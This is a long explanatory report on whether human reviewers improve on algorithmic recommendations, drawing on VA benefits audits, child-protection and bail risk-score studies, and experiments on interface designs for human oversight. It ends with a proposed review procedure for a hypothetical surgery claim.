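| Suggested disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
| Suggested start date for payments | 160 | 12 | None found |
| Prompt to consider a "housebound" payment | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Warning that two ratings count the same symptoms | 25,900 | 61 | About 4,700 |
| Warning against a needless re-examination | 660 | 137 | About 480 |

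About 45,600 of the 50,800 overrides were right and 5,200 were wrong, a much lower error rate than in the invented Ashby office, where a third of overrides were wrong. But many of the correct overrides only dismissed a false alarm, which takes less skill than finding an error that nobody has flagged. The suggested disability ratings are a better test, because staff had to replace the software's answer with their own. They are comparable to the early results from Britain's disability matching tool, when agents corrected most of the matches.

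All 24 rating overrides that the inspectors sampled were right. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent. VA's own review the following year, which focused on rating overrides, found only about 64 percent accurate. If that had been the true rate for the inspectors' cases, the chance that all 24 would be correct was about one in 45,000, so the two reviews must have looked at different kinds of cases or applied different standards. Even at 64 percent, most overrides were right, so review probably still improved the ratings.

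Staff did worst with the warning about re-examinations, where nearly three-quarters of overrides were wrong. One employee scheduled an unnecessary examination and left a temporary 100 percent rating in place when it should have fallen to 10 percent, causing an overpayment of about $16,000. VA had stopped routinely checking overrides in 2019, partly because most seemed to be correct, so employees who made such mistakes seldom heard about them.

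Like any audit of overrides, this one left out the wrong suggestions that staff accepted. There may have been many of these among the start dates for payments. Staff overrode the date calculator only about 160 times in six months, and every sampled override was right, but the VA Office of Inspector General's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should Take* (2025) had found problems with the calculator's accuracy. It examined claims under a 2022 law on toxic exposure and estimated that VA had set the wrong start date for about 26,100 of 131,000 claims in the law's first year, according to *VA Watchdog* (2025). Staff caused some of these errors by deciding claims before gathering all the evidence, and the two inspections covered different periods. Still, if the calculator was wrong in even 1 percent of a similar number of claims, it would produce 1,310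 wrong dates a year, about four times the number staff were overriding.

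## Do caseworkers and judges improve on risk scores?

VA's inspectors could judge an override by checking the claim file against the law, but nobody can check a risk score that way because it predicts something that has not happened yet. To learn whether a caseworker or judge was right to disagree with a score, researchers have to find out what happened to the child or defendant afterwards and work out what would have happened if the decision had followed the score.

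The best evidence comes from child protection and criminal courts. Hospitals, police and courts record injuries, arrests and missed hearings, so researchers don't have to rely on an agency's assessment of its own work. In some places, a lottery determined which cases came with a score. In Pennsylvania, a computer fault caused staff to see wrong scores, creating an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

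Most of these tools are older statistical models that calculate a score from a person's history and do not process case notes or produce written explanations. The results therefore apply more directly to fraud scores and claims triage than to decisions drafted by a language model.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for its child protection hotline in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the children are to be taken into care or reported again, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the screen displays a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

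For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the score's inputs, so many of the scores shown to screeners were wrong, though usually only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their sample had 11,802 reports, from data that ran to December 2017. They left out reports that the county was legally required to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

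Screeners seemed to catch many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports, compared with about 30 percent when a score in that range was correct or too high. The extra visits seem to have been worthwhile. When the score had been too low, investigators accepted more than half of the families they visited for services, compared with only 15 percent when it had been correct or too high.

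Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory and about 45 percent of reports overall. The mistaken labels may therefore have led to some needless visits, although these families may also have been riskier than average.

The main weakness is that De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the tool's corrected score as the right answer, although it is only a prediction. A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low, because she would have worked from the true records. Screeners did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 71 percent of reports with a corrected score high enough for the mandatory label after the launch, up from 58 percent before. But the data cannot show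 whether they noticed particular errors or just gave the score little weight.

Either way, the screeners had enough information and experience to disagree with the score. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's history, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The fault resembles an omission in a language model's summary, so the result is encouraging for agencies whose reviewers still open the records. It gives little reason to expect the same from a reviewer like Ray Dolan's adjuster if she reads only the chronology.

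### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. According to a summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the score's decisions would have been racially biased, and screeners reduced the bias by overriding the score when it was wrong.

The comparison is partly hypothetical because the county never based decisions on the score alone. Researchers have to choose the cut-off score above which a case would have been investigated, and a different cut-off could produce a different racial gap.

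A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved. Suppose a score alone would send investigators to 50 of 100 Black families and 35 of 100 white families, and screeners change this to 43 and 36. The gap falls from 15 points to 7. If the children in the seven Black families no longer investigated were safe, the screeners prevented needless investigations, but if some were in danger, the screeners narrowed the gap by leaving them unprotected.

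De-Arteaga and colleagues compared Allegheny County before and after the tool's launch. They found that investigations of Black children fell slightly and those of white children rose slightly, and concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities. The county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports that the tool and its accompanying policies may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure.

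Judges' discretion has increased racial disparities in some courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

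In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether giving social workers a risk score makes children safer. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For each household, the researchers randomly made the score available to the team or hid it.

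The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated a child's chance of being placed in foster care within two years. It came from a regression model trained on about 500,000 earlier records and relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

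Children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children with the worst hospital records fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, or about 20 fewer children, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

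These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. In January 2025 Grimon and Mills had estimated the fall in injuries at 29 percent. They also withdrew a highly significant result about disparities after tracing it to an error in their use of statistical software. The main finding still holds after these revisions, but its size is less certain.

The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and were no more likely to visit a high-scoring child when they could see the score. Seeing the score changed which children they picked for reasons other than a high score. When the team had seen the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when it had not, and the children whom teams decided not to visit had fewer serious hospital visits later.

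Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history quickly, so the team could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted that history. With the score available, the notes more often included who had custody and what had changed recently. For example, two children might both score 18, but an investigator visited one last month and the other has just moved in with a relative nobody has checked. A team that thinks about such differences will choose better than one that treats the two children the same. Nearly all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. The trial cannot rule out that seeing any number would have prompted the same discussion.

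The trial also could not test the score without the workers, because state law requires an investigation of some children who would score low, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the score alone had picked the riskiest 30 percent. They assumed, in the score's favour, that skipping a visit would have done no harm to children whom workers had visited but the score would not have picked. They then tried a range of values for how much a visit helps. Under realistic values, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. The evidence that workers improved on the score is therefore weaker than the evidence that the score helped them make better decisions.

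Comparing who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose to investigate without the score. The trial also suggests that the score helped workers stop over-investigating low-risk Black children, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

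Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because many abused children never see a doctor and many injured children have had accidents. But they are independent of the agency. In the agency's own records, abuse could look more common simply because better-targeted agency visits found more of it.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

In court data, the outcome is often missing because researchers can see whether police rearrest a released defendant, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selection problem or the selective labels problem.

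Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and detains 20, and police rearrest 12 of the 80. If her only aim is to prevent rearrests, she has made at least 12 mistakes. If none of the 20 detained defendants would have offended, she has made 32, but we can't tell from the records whether they would have. Judging by rearrests alone also makes strict judges look better than they are, because a judge who detained everybody would have none.

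Child protection has a milder version of this problem. Hospitals record injuries whether or not an investigator visited, but a visit may prevent an injury, so nobody can see how a visited child would have fared without it. Grimon and Mills deal with this by comparing all children whose scores were available with all whose scores were hidden. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly avoid it by using the corrected score as their standard, and Cheng and colleagues measure the racial gap in decisions, not outcomes.

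A lottery can solve part of the problem in court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how, using a trial of a bail score. Their method can be illustrated with invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 550 |
| Released, new offence | 140 | 130 |
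| Required to pay bail, behaviour if released unknown | 300 | 320 |

The lottery makes the groups alike, so about the same number of people in each should stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released 10 fewer of these people, so she must have required 10 more of them to pay bail. She also released 10 fewer people who went on to offend. The score therefore added 10 mistakes of one kind and removed 10 of the other, which left her total number of mistakes unchanged, although nobody knows that total. The method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, for instance because they never learn whether she saw it.

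### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) first reported the trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to score his risk of missing court and his risk of committing a new crime. It also produces a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns the scores and flag into a recommendation to release the defendant without bail or to require cash bail.

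*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Both trials randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. Researchers recorded its recommendation either way, so they can also count how often judges' decisions differed from recommendations the judges had not seen. The table gives shares of all cases, and "release" means release without cash bail.

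| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge releases, PSA does not | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge does not release, PSA does | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Neither releases | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Overrides were mostly lenient in Wisconsin and overwhelmingly harsh in Utah.

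In Wisconsin, showing the PSA reduced disagreement from about 30 to 25 percent of the 1,891 cases, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of decisions. They also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. They could not determine this exactly from the lottery, so they calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. For missed hearings and new violent crimes, the PSA alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge, mainly by recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

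The trial's main weakness is that it covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge. Their paper dates from October 2024, so that result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

In Utah, showing judges the PSA raised releases without bail from 18.3 to 23.6 percent of cases. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that about 16 percent of defendants were rearrested within two years when the PSA was hidden and 17 percent when it was shown, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the extra releases involved only about 5 in every 100 defendants, so a change in how often they were rearrested would barely affect the overall rate.

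It is harder to say whether Utah's harsh overrides were justified. Among defendants for whom the hidden PSA would have recommended release, police rearrested or cited 14.0 percent of those required to pay bail and 9.8 percent of those who were not. The judges may have identified the riskier people from the arresting officer's account, or some defendants may have offended because they could not pay and lost their jobs while in jail.

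Imai and colleagues try to separate these explanations by comparing people whose files looked alike to the judge. This comparison is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. It would still fail if, for example, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the PSA's development, also helped fund the study.

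### When most judges do worse

One judge in Wisconsin did better than the score, but may not be typical. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city, using records that begin in October 2016. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than overriding the same number of cases at random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

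The score was not provided at random, so the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, and how those defendants behave helps researchers estimate what the people detained by strict judges would have done if released. The main weakness is that no judge releases the defendants who look most dangerous, so researchers have to extrapolate their behaviour from that of other defendants.

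Judges may also follow a recommendation because they expect less blame if the defendant offends, as Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The study used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Because the study measures decisions and not defendants' later behaviour, it avoids the selection problem but cannot show whether the extra leniency was wise.

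Public scrutiny did not make judges use the algorithm better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how often defendants broke the rules.

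Results from sentencing have also been disappointing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk score for felony cases that was meant to reduce the prison population. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

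Grimon and Mills classify this as a cut-off study. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike but get different recommendations, so researchers can compare the two groups as a whole, including those sent to prison. But the result may not hold for people far from the cut-off. Prison also makes the outcome harder to interpret, since someone serving a longer sentence has less time outside to reoffend.

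### When does an override help?

The most useful overrides in these studies drew on relevant information that the score lacked. Allegheny's screeners had information from the call and the correct records. Colorado's teams had the new allegation, which the tool's designers had left out partly to keep workers attentive. A reviewer who has only the facts used in the score must weigh them better than a model fitted to thousands of cases to improve on it, which is much harder.

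Extra information alone does not ensure that judges improve on an algorithm. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm, even though they could see information it did not have. The study found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking details. A shocking police report, for example, may be a poor guide to whether the defendant will return to court.

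Reviewers may improve on a risk score by judging how a decision would change a person's behavior, rather than how likely the person is to offend. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without bail, those whom bail would stop from offending, those who would offend either way, and those whom bail would push into offending. An ordinary risk score does not distinguish the second group from the third, because both would offend if released without bail. A reviewer who could tell them apart would be right to override some high scores. But nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, so the reviewer could also be wrong for years without finding out.

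Some overrides look like mistakes because the judge has a different aim. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other objectives. In the 2019 version of their paper, for example, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may believe that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 35-year-old who did the same thing. If the law lets her consider that, a rise in reoffending is a harm resulting from her choice, but it does not prove that she misjudged the risk. An agency needs to decide which aims its reviewers may pursue before it scores their overrides.

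Wider research on people working with AI also gives reason for caution. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. A combination can fall short of this standard and still improve on the person alone, as when a person makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, an AI makes 10 and the two together make 14. The Colorado trial mainly tested whether the score helped the workers, so its good result does not contradict the meta-analysis. Citing Vaccaro and colleagues, Grimon and Mills say that combinations work better when people have more knowledge of the task than the AI has and know where their advantage lies.

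That advantage may shrink as agencies adopt language models. The Colorado tool could not read the new allegation, so every team knew what it had to add. A current model could read the allegation, the old case notes and the medical records together, and a worker might reasonably assume that its output reflected everything in them. To add anything, she would need to get information from outside the file, for example by calling the child's school, or have enough time with the records to find what the model had missed.

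## Which changes make review more effective?

An agency that wants reviewers to make better overrides can change what they see on screen, which cases they receive, or the terms of their job. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the screen, usually in short experiments with people who do not review cases for a living. The evidence for changing which cases reviewers receive or the terms of their job is more indirect, although these changes may matter just as much.

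### Deciding before the recommendation appears

An adjuster who records her own answer before seeing the software's cannot anchor that first answer on it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 150 people from Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating for one of them contradicted the statements. For that defendant, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after.

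Most of this advantage disappeared at the next step. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 percent gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first accepted the AI's rating. Another 32 finished on "medium", though some of them may have chosen it from the start. The number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct judgment. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again produced better initial judgments but no better final answers.

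Other results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. People were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a similar experiment and found that judging first can improve people's overall level of reliance on an AI without necessarily helping them tell which of its recommendations are better than their own judgments.

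Experts also move towards the software's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts' final estimates were on average about halfway between their own independent assessment and the AI's, whether or not the AI's was better. If Ray Dolan's adjuster thought his back claim needed a reserve of $30,000 and then saw the software's $12,000, the same shift would lower her estimate to $21,000.

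An agency should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer on file, so that it can see when she changes her mind. It could also send disagreements between her and the AI to someone else instead of asking her to resolve them. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar process in which a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee examines any discrepancy.

A reviewer who decides before seeing the software's recommendation has to do the whole job herself. If that takes 20 minutes and checking the recommendation takes three, deciding first adds 17 minutes a case. The extra time is easier to justify for refusals than for routine approvals.

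### Prompts to pause

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, right 75 percent of the time, suggested answers and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or answering the question themselves.

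These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice. When the AI had misidentified the ingredient, participants who faced an obstacle followed its suggestion 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Those who faced an obstacle also chose the right ingredient more often, 27 percent of the time compared with 8 percent. But people with no AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so the obstacles only partly offset the effect of the wrong advice. None of the three obstacles worked significantly better than the others.

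Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57 percent with an obstacle and 56 percent without. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent with an obstacle when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the obstacles made people rely less on correct advice.

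This trade-off could be worse in an agency, where wrong recommendations are usually rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If prompts had the same effects there, reviewers would get 19 more of those 100 cases right and 45 fewer of the other 900. On these figures, prompts reduce errors only if more than about one recommendation in five is wrong. The estimated loss is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but it is a reason to use prompts on selected cases, such as refusals that a doctor disputes.

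Prompts take time. The eight reviewers in the invented benefits agency have 52 hours a day between them, and a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 cases would use more than eight of those hours. Participants also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

In a later test, however, three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). The prompts did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who enjoy it benefited more on average. An agency that tests prompts on its keenest volunteers may therefore overestimate how much they will help the rest of its staff.

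### Explanations and links to the records

Explanations can make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which some participants also saw the outcome the AI predicted. They overrode only 29 percent of its wrong recommendations, apparently a smaller share than participants who didn't see the predicted outcome. Overall accuracy stayed at about 66 percent, which suggests they also accepted more of the right recommendations.

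Explanations of an AI's predictions may not help professionals either. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study in which about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Explaining how a biased AI had reached its predictions did not offset the effect of its bias.

Showing reviewers how confident the software is may not help much. The EDPS's 2026 checklist on human oversight recommends confidence scores, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between people who saw only an explanation and people who were also told when the AI was uncertain.

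Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A paragraph on why Dolan's injury is probably old does not meet that condition, because the adjuster can't check it without reading his records. Linking each statement to its source page might meet it, since she could then check a date or diagnosis in seconds.

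Links help reviewers catch false statements but are much less useful for catching omissions. Suppose Dolan's chronology has 40 entries and the adjuster spends 15 seconds on each link. In 10 minutes she could confirm that every entry is accurate without opening the page that records his recovery. She would be more likely to find that page if the software also listed the pages it had not used, or if she searched the records for phrases such as "full duties". A link might have been enough for the veteran whose summary sheet left out a third blood pressure reading from the same day, if it had taken the rater to a page that showed all three.

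### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Under a method called learning to defer, an agency trains a model to decide which cases the software should handle and which should go to a reviewer. It needs past cases for which it knows the software's answer, a reviewer's unaided answer and the right answer. From these, the model learns to estimate how likely the software and the reviewer are to be wrong in a new case. The agency sends the case to a reviewer if

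(chance the software is wrong − chance the reviewer is wrong) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a review costs $30 and an error costs $1,000, review is worth its cost only when the software is more than 3 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the adjuster. On a simple strain, the software might be wrong 2 percent of the time and the adjuster 6 percent, so the claim is left to the software. For a worker with two earlier injuries, the software might be wrong 25 percent of the time and the adjuster 12 percent. Sending that claim to the adjuster would cost $30 and save an expected $130 in errors.

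The method fails when the software is wrong but the model estimates a low chance of error. The software's data includes Dolan's old back complaint but not his recovery. If refusal was right in 98 percent of past claims that looked like his, the model will put the chance of an error at 2 percent and leave his claim with the software. That may be a good estimate for the whole group, but it is useless to Dolan, because neither the recommendation nor the estimate takes account of the recovery that makes his case different. The model may also have been trained on past refusals that were wrong but that nobody appealed.

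Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025) explains that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits and so may not hand over control when they should. An agency therefore needs at least one way of referring cases that does not depend on the software, such as sending a reviewer every refusal the treating doctor disputes. Where the law requires a person to review every refusal, the agency can still use the estimates to decide how much time to spend on each one.

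Showing reviewers every recommendation doesn't guarantee that they will catch even the biggest errors, because reviewers who don't know the right answer can't tell which errors are large. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants monitored an algorithm's predictions of how people had ranked on a task. They adjusted 64 percent of predictions with small errors but only 60 percent of those with large errors (at least 26 percentile points). When they adjusted a large error, they moved the prediction by less than 10 points on average.

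### Mixing in cases that the software did not flag

If an investigator receives only flagged cases, each file arrives with a hint that something is wrong. An agency can weaken that hint by adding unflagged cases and not telling her which are which. She then has to judge each file on its contents, and the agency learns which problems the flags miss.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims protects few individuals unless the sample is large. In the earlier example, the pool's triage tool left 175 back claims unflagged, including Dolan's and one other that would become expensive. If managers gave senior adjusters 20 of these at random, the sample would have about a one in nine chance of including Dolan's claim and about a one in five chance of including at least one of the two missed claims. The pool might need several years of samples to notice a pattern in what the tool misses.

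Mixing in randomly chosen cases works better for claims files than for investigations, because reading another file does the claimant no harm. A fraud interview or a visit from child protection staff can be distressing, so an agency would need a strong reason to impose one on people chosen at random. The agency could have staff examine the records first and contact only the people whose files raised a concern.

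### Letting software approve but not refuse

New Zealand's accident insurer already lets software approve claims but not refuse them, and Medicare's WISeR pilot has a similar rule. Eligible people get a quick answer, and staff have more time for the claims that remain. The rule also limits the effect of high-confidence errors, since Dolan's surgery request would go to a person regardless of the software's confidence.

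Wrong approvals can go unnoticed because claimants rarely appeal them. In one year, at least 160 of the death benefits that VA's software granted led to a wrong payment. Some people who receive too much may later have to repay money they have already spent.

A random audit can estimate the error rate without reviewing every approval. If auditors found 4 wrong approvals in a sample of 200, the true rate would probably be between 0.5 and 5 percent. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate and says samples should include different outcomes, such as positive and negative ones.

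Reviewers may also treat a referral as a recommendation to refuse if they know that the software approves straightforward claims and assume that the rest are suspicious. At the New Zealand insurer, however, most referred claims were probably straightforward. Telling staff this, or mixing in claims that the software would have approved, could correct the assumption with little extra work.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

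The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration officials should consider for action next. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, they have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group learned this from documents it obtained, and argues that the design encourages officials to accept recommendations.

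The Home Office disputes that its staff merely approve what the tool recommends. It told the information regulator that IPIC follows fixed rules, that staff may reject its recommendations and are encouraged to do so when an action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) accepts this description. It also notes that an accepted recommendation takes effect only when an official enters the action in another system. This step takes some effort but does not require the official to explain why the action is right.

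Solicitors quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons. This fits the reported design but does not show how many of those recommendations were wrong. Polish job centre counsellors also had to justify changes to profiles and made them in fewer than 1 percent of cases, though they faced other pressures to leave profiles alone.

Requiring reasons whether reviewers accept or reject a recommendation could take up much of their time. If they accept 940 of 1,000 recommendations a day and spend two minutes explaining each acceptance, they will use 31 of their 52 hours. They would also soon start pasting in the same sentence. An agency could instead require reasons only for adverse decisions, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the software, and require those reasons to be specific. For Dolan, the adjuster might have to cite the strongest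 evidence in favour of surgery and say why it is not enough, which she could not honestly do without looking for that evidence.

### Time, training and feedback

In a checklist for EU institutions, EDPS advises them to set a maximum workload for each shift, keep reviewers free of other tasks while they oversee a system, and require breaks after demanding decisions. The checklist does not estimate how much these measures help. *Stuck on Suggestions* offers some support, because it found that experts relied more heavily on the AI's advice under time pressure.

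Protected time can require few staff hours if an agency limits it to refusals. If Dolan's pool received 30 recommendations a year to refuse treatment for back injuries, an hour for each would take less than one working week of an adjuster's time. But a Medicare vendor with thousands of refusals a month would have to hire more clinicians.

In principle, training works best when it covers errors that staff will meet in their work. EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures, and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. An adjuster would probably learn more from spending an hour finding the recovery notes that the software left out of ten old chronologies than from a lecture on automation bias.

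Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people who were not medical professionals picked up in a simulated medical task. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, personnel and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one despite a specific warning. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

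Feedback shows a reviewer when her trust is misplaced, but routine feedback could make her less careful. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, a message after every case will mostly confirm that she could safely have agreed. Feedback after every search also made people miss more rare targets in the visual search experiments. It might be better to hold a monthly meeting about a few audited cases, including wrong recommendations that staff accepted, and show the software's overall error rate alongside them. EDPS also suggests testing staff periodically without the software, which would show whether they were losing the skill to check it.

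### Pay and targets

Screen design will not help much if reviewers lose money or fall behind whenever they disagree with the software. The regulator's audit guidance, the ICO's *Human review*, says reviewers should have enough independence to challenge decisions. At a minimum, their pay and appraisals should not depend on how many claims they refuse or how closely they follow the software. An agency that pays its contractor for each refusal, as Medicare does in WISeR, should check how the contractor rewards its clinicians.

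A speed target can favour accepting recommendations even when there is no target for acceptance. Suppose an adjuster has to finish 40 cases in 6.5 hours, and accepting a recommendation takes 8 minutes while rejecting it takes 18 because she has to write an explanation. She can reject at most seven and still meet the target. Giving her credit for the extra time would remove the penalty for rejecting. The agency could also judge her on a large enough sample of her decisions, including both approvals and refusals.

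### A procedure for Dolan's surgery request

The table shows how the better-supported changes would apply when Dolan's surgeon asks the pool to pay for the operation. "Field" means evidence from real cases, and "laboratory" means evidence from experiments with made-up or simulated tasks.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The software may approve the request but not refuse it. The pool audits a random sample of approvals. | Field evidence that agencies can run such a system and that it makes some wrong payments |
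| 2. Any other request goes to an adjuster who can approve surgery and has an hour free of other work. The software's recommendation and draft letter stay hidden. | Laboratory evidence on time pressure, and judgment on the length of time |
| 3. She reads the original records and calls the surgeon if Dolan's history is unclear. | Field evidence from child protection that staff can add information the software lacks |
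| 4. She records her own answer and the pages that support it. | Laboratory |
| 5. The software shows its recommendation, with a link to the records for each statement. | Laboratory evidence on easy checking, and judgment on links |
| 6. If the two answers differ, a second adjuster decides from the records. | Judgment, based on laboratory evidence that people abandon correct answers |
| 7. Whoever refuses the surgery writes down the best evidence for it and why it is not enough. | Judgment |
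| 8. Both adjusters learn the result of any appeal or audit, and the pool uses mistakes in training. | Judgment |

If the adjuster finds the recovery note in step 3, she will probably record that the pool should pay. The software will then recommend refusal, with a fluent letter and accurate links to the old back complaint. Without step 6, she might abandon her correct answer, as some of Agudo and colleagues' participants did, perhaps for a compromise such as asking for another scan while Dolan waits in pain.

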